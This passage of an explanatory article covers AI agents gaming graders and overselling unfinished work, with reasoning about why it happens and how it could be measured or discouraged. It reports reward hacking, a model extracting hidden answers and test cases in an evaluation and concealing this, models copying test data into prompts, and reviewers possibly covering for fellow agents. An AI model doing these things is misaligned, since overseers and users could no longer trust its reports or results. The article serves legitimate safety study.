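A reviewer that knows what to look for helps a great deal, but making more attempts offsets part of that benefit. Greenblatt saw more cheating when he used more computation on a task, including by choosing among attempts, though those tasks may also have been more prone to cheating.

He estimates that instructions and reviewers tailored to a specific fault solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but tailoring them required his own judgement about what was going wrong. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less well when its agents had already used periodic reviews to steer their work. Wong and colleagues found something similar in training, where policies that had learned to fool one judge also fooled others.

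### Four explanations

Greenblatt mainly blames poor grading during reinforcement learning. In an invented example of how this could produce the behaviour he saw, a task has one hard part, which the model completes in 30% of attempts. The grader gives 1 for work that seems complete and 0.5 for work with a visible gap or failure.

| What the model does | Average reward if the grader notices 40% of omissions | Average reward if it notices 80% |
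|---|---|---|
| Attempts the hard part | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Skips it and says nothing | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Skips it and says so | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model gets a higher expected reward for trying than for silently skipping only if the grader detects more than 70% of omissions. Disclosing an omission never gets a higher expected reward than staying silent, even if the grader detects almost all omissions, because the penalty is the same whether the model discloses the omission or the grader finds it.

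Limited ability could explain some of this behaviour. A model that relaxes a difficult constraint may not understand why it matters, and one that tests only small pieces of a program may have poor engineering judgement. Greenblatt accepts that ability and motivation are hard to separate in many of his examples. Models can name a fault when asked, which suggests they could have reported it unprompted, but the question also hints that there is a fault to find. When he asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, it sometimes assumed there was one, and once it kept asking him where it was.

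Another possibility is that the model oversells out of habit. If reassuring summaries raised its scores throughout training, it may keep writing them without considering their effect. One way to check is to give the model evidence that the habit no longer works. A model that chose its words for their effect on the reader would stop overselling to someone who plainly dislikes it. Opus can explain accurately why such a user dislikes overselling and then oversell again, which looks more like habit than pursuit of approval.

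Supporters of this view add that models known for cheating on tests are useful and mostly well behaved in everyday programming. They suggest that cheating depends on whether a task looks like a graded exercise, with a fixed goal and a score at the end. But graded exercises also tend to be long and unsupervised, as Greenblatt's projects were, so length and lack of supervision may matter more than resemblance to a test. An experiment could vary the three separately. User satisfaction is also weak evidence that models behave well in everyday programming, since users would be satisfied with faulty work that looked good.

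The most worrying explanation is score-seeking, in which a model works out what a grader will reward and acts accordingly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats this as one of a wider family of motives. A classic reward-seeker pursues high reward in the current episode, but training could equally favour pursuing something that usually accompanies reward, such as appearing to have done the task.

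The same behaviour can come from different motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the research group Apollo recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent had learned to run right instead of to seek the coin. To distinguish such motives in language models, the team trained contrasting beliefs about the grader's preferences into a model and measured whether its behaviour followed them. Sensitivity to those preferences grew during reinforcement learning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly reports that, in a simple setting where hints about the reward conflict with direct instructions, the model increasingly followed the hints as training for capabilities went on.

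In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (2026), Redwood Research concludes that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack rewards because doing so raises their score. It also reports that recent models act to raise the scores of other agents working alongside them. If that holds up, an AI reviewer might overlook faults in its fellow agents' work to raise their scores.

These findings come mostly from tests and graded tasks, while the case for habit comes mostly from ordinary use, so both explanations could be right. Greenblatt suspects a jumble of motives that happened to do well in training. The difference matters in practice because developers can learn to spot a fixed habit, which takes the same form each time, while a model that pursues the score may change its methods once a grader starts to catch them.

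### Forecasts, and what has happened since

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to getting useful work from models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work is about as hard as doing it.

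Half of that year has now passed, and the evidence is mixed. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

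The cheating made the result almost meaningless. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, and METR cautions that the wording of the test instructions can affect cheating rates. Because these tasks are scored automatically, they are better evidence about exploiting a score than about overselling a research report.

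Developers' system cards, the documents on testing and risks that they publish with new models, give mixed evidence. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that the model went beyond what the user intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. According to Buntz, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results" in the card. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in its card as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure. Greenblatt, who had not used the model, noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. He also argued that results on a fixed set of tests can improve without users seeing any improvement, because the misbehaviour is concentrated on tasks near a model's limits, and those tasks change as models improve.

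Models also game tasks that involve no programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well through unintended actions, five of them without programming. Every model did this at a noticeable rate in most settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate, and precautions at the time of use reduced it but did not eliminate it. Claude's low rates can be consistent with Greenblatt's account, because he was describing much larger tasks and a model can oversell its work without exploiting a scoring rule.

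### Measuring the gap between looking done and being done

A direct measure needs two scores for the same work, one that a model can game and one that it can't easily. Suppose a spam filter built on a language model labels 75% of test messages correctly, and a developer asks a coding assistant to add new examples to the filter's instructions. If the score then rises to 95% on the test set but only to 77% on fresh messages, the 18-point gap is only apparent success.

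One developer tried the first half of this in 2026 with four coding models, running each 20 times. The models had access to the test messages, and copying those into the instructions would raise the score without improving the filter. Qwen3-coder copied them in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of its 11 cases and Qwen in none. The test covered a single small task and mixed older and newer models, and the developer did not measure the gap in scores.

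The second score is hard to obtain for work that experts cannot readily check. One solution is to use judges who have already spent months on the question. For example, a developer could give an agent a question that specialists have answered but not yet published, then ask those specialists to judge its report. The agent might complete every technical step and win a quick reviewer's approval, yet draw a conclusion that the specialists reject. Repeating this test often enough to estimate how frequently that happens would be expensive, and the specialists may judge a rival to their own work harshly.

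### The argument about faulty alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is a critical example of hard-to-check work. AI companies may soon rely on AI systems for much of it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that plausible but faulty research results are more likely to lead to disaster than an AI system that schemes against its developers.

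In his scenario, a company asks an early but capable system how to control a far more intelligent successor. The system produces a proposal that looks sound but is flawed. Nobody can safely test it, because that would mean building the successor, and the company's researchers lack the experience to find the flaw by reading. They adopt the proposal and go ahead with the successor, though neither they nor the AI system intends any harm.

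Greenblatt has a similar worry and calls a world of capable but sloppy AI systems "Slopolis". He is more optimistic than Wentworth that some employees would notice the problem and that countermeasures would help.

An AI system may be able to build a dangerous successor while its work is still too sloppy for alignment research, because bad ideas fail faster in capability research than in safety research. Suppose a system proposes 100 ways to make AI more capable and 100 ways to make it safe, and ten of each would work. Suppose also that trial runs eliminate 95% of the bad capability ideas, while expert review eliminates only 30% of the bad safety ideas. This difference is a reply to the natural objection that only weak systems produce work that looks good and fails, so a system too sloppy for alignment research would also be too sloppy to build a dangerous successor, and progress will fix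 both problems.

| Invented example | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 10 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Making AI safe | 10 | 63 | 14% |

The same system, with the same rate of good ideas, speeds up a field where work is easy to check and fills the other with mistakes. Progress would solve this only if it improved the ideas or the means of checking them before capability research had gone too far. Mathematics shows that the means of checking can matter more than the subject. In early 2025, models often wrote convincing proofs that tacitly assumed what they were supposed to prove, but a program can check a proof written in a formal language. No such program exists for an argument about how a future system will behave.

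Sceptics also object that companies might go ahead even if their AI systems admitted that they had no solution, and that people can convince themselves of a bad plan without any help from AI. Honest systems would therefore change little unless someone with the power to halt the work listened to them.

Some who share Wentworth's concern want to improve how models reason, so that they apply what they know wherever it is relevant, put valid reasoning ahead of reaching a desired conclusion, and recognise the limits of their knowledge. One source of ideas is logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Supporters would share such methods with leading companies even if that sped up AI development, because those companies are the most likely to act on faulty research. Critics answer that sound reasoning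 about unfamiliar problems is the main thing AI systems still lack before they become dangerous, so these methods would bring the danger closer as fast as they improved reasoning.

### Rewarding candour

If a model earns more reward by staying silent about a gap than by disclosing it, developers can try to change that. OpenAI has tested what it calls confessions, in which the model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the reward for the answer.

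Greenblatt's experience suggests that this could work for omissions, since models usually admitted them when asked. The reward still depends on a judge that can tell whether a report is honest. Suppose a model has skipped part of a task. If it admits this, the judge can confirm the omission 90% of the time and rewards the report. If it claims to have finished, the judge discovers the omission only 40% of the time, so it rewards the false claim 60% of the time. Admissions are rewarded more often because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. Trained critics can help judges for the same reason.

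Now suppose the fault is a subtle gap in a conceptual argument. The judge can confirm the gap only half the time when the model admits it, and finds it only 10% of the time when the model doesn't. The model would then be rewarded 50% of the time for admitting the gap and 90% of the time for denying it, so training would favour denial where candour matters most. Rewarding honesty also cannot reveal a fault that the model has not recognised.

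Confessions can also be false. In the spam-filter trial, the developer accused every model of copying test messages, and the two that never had did not dispute it in any run. Some of their examples did resemble the test messages, so a partial admission may have been fair, but a confession is weak evidence if the model accepts any accusation. A fair test would include work known to be sound and count how often the model confesses to faults in it.

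### Better grading for the hardest tasks

Greenblatt thinks developers will ultimately need evaluations of open-ended work that is very hard to check, and will have to train models to do well on them. He expects these evaluations to be hard to build. Commercial pressure should push companies to fix the faults that customers notice, but it gives them less reason to pay for careful grading of conceptual research, where faults may take years to appear and specialists may disagree about whether they are faults. He therefore advises safety researchers to focus on such work and leave everyday programming to the companies.

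Companies could also train models on real projects, where consequences would eventually expose some unfinished work that a grader misses. Greenblatt thinks they probably will, partly to fix the problems he describes. He worries that the reward would then depend on whether anyone discovers a fault. A capable model trained this way might learn to do the work properly, or to hide its shortcuts for longer.
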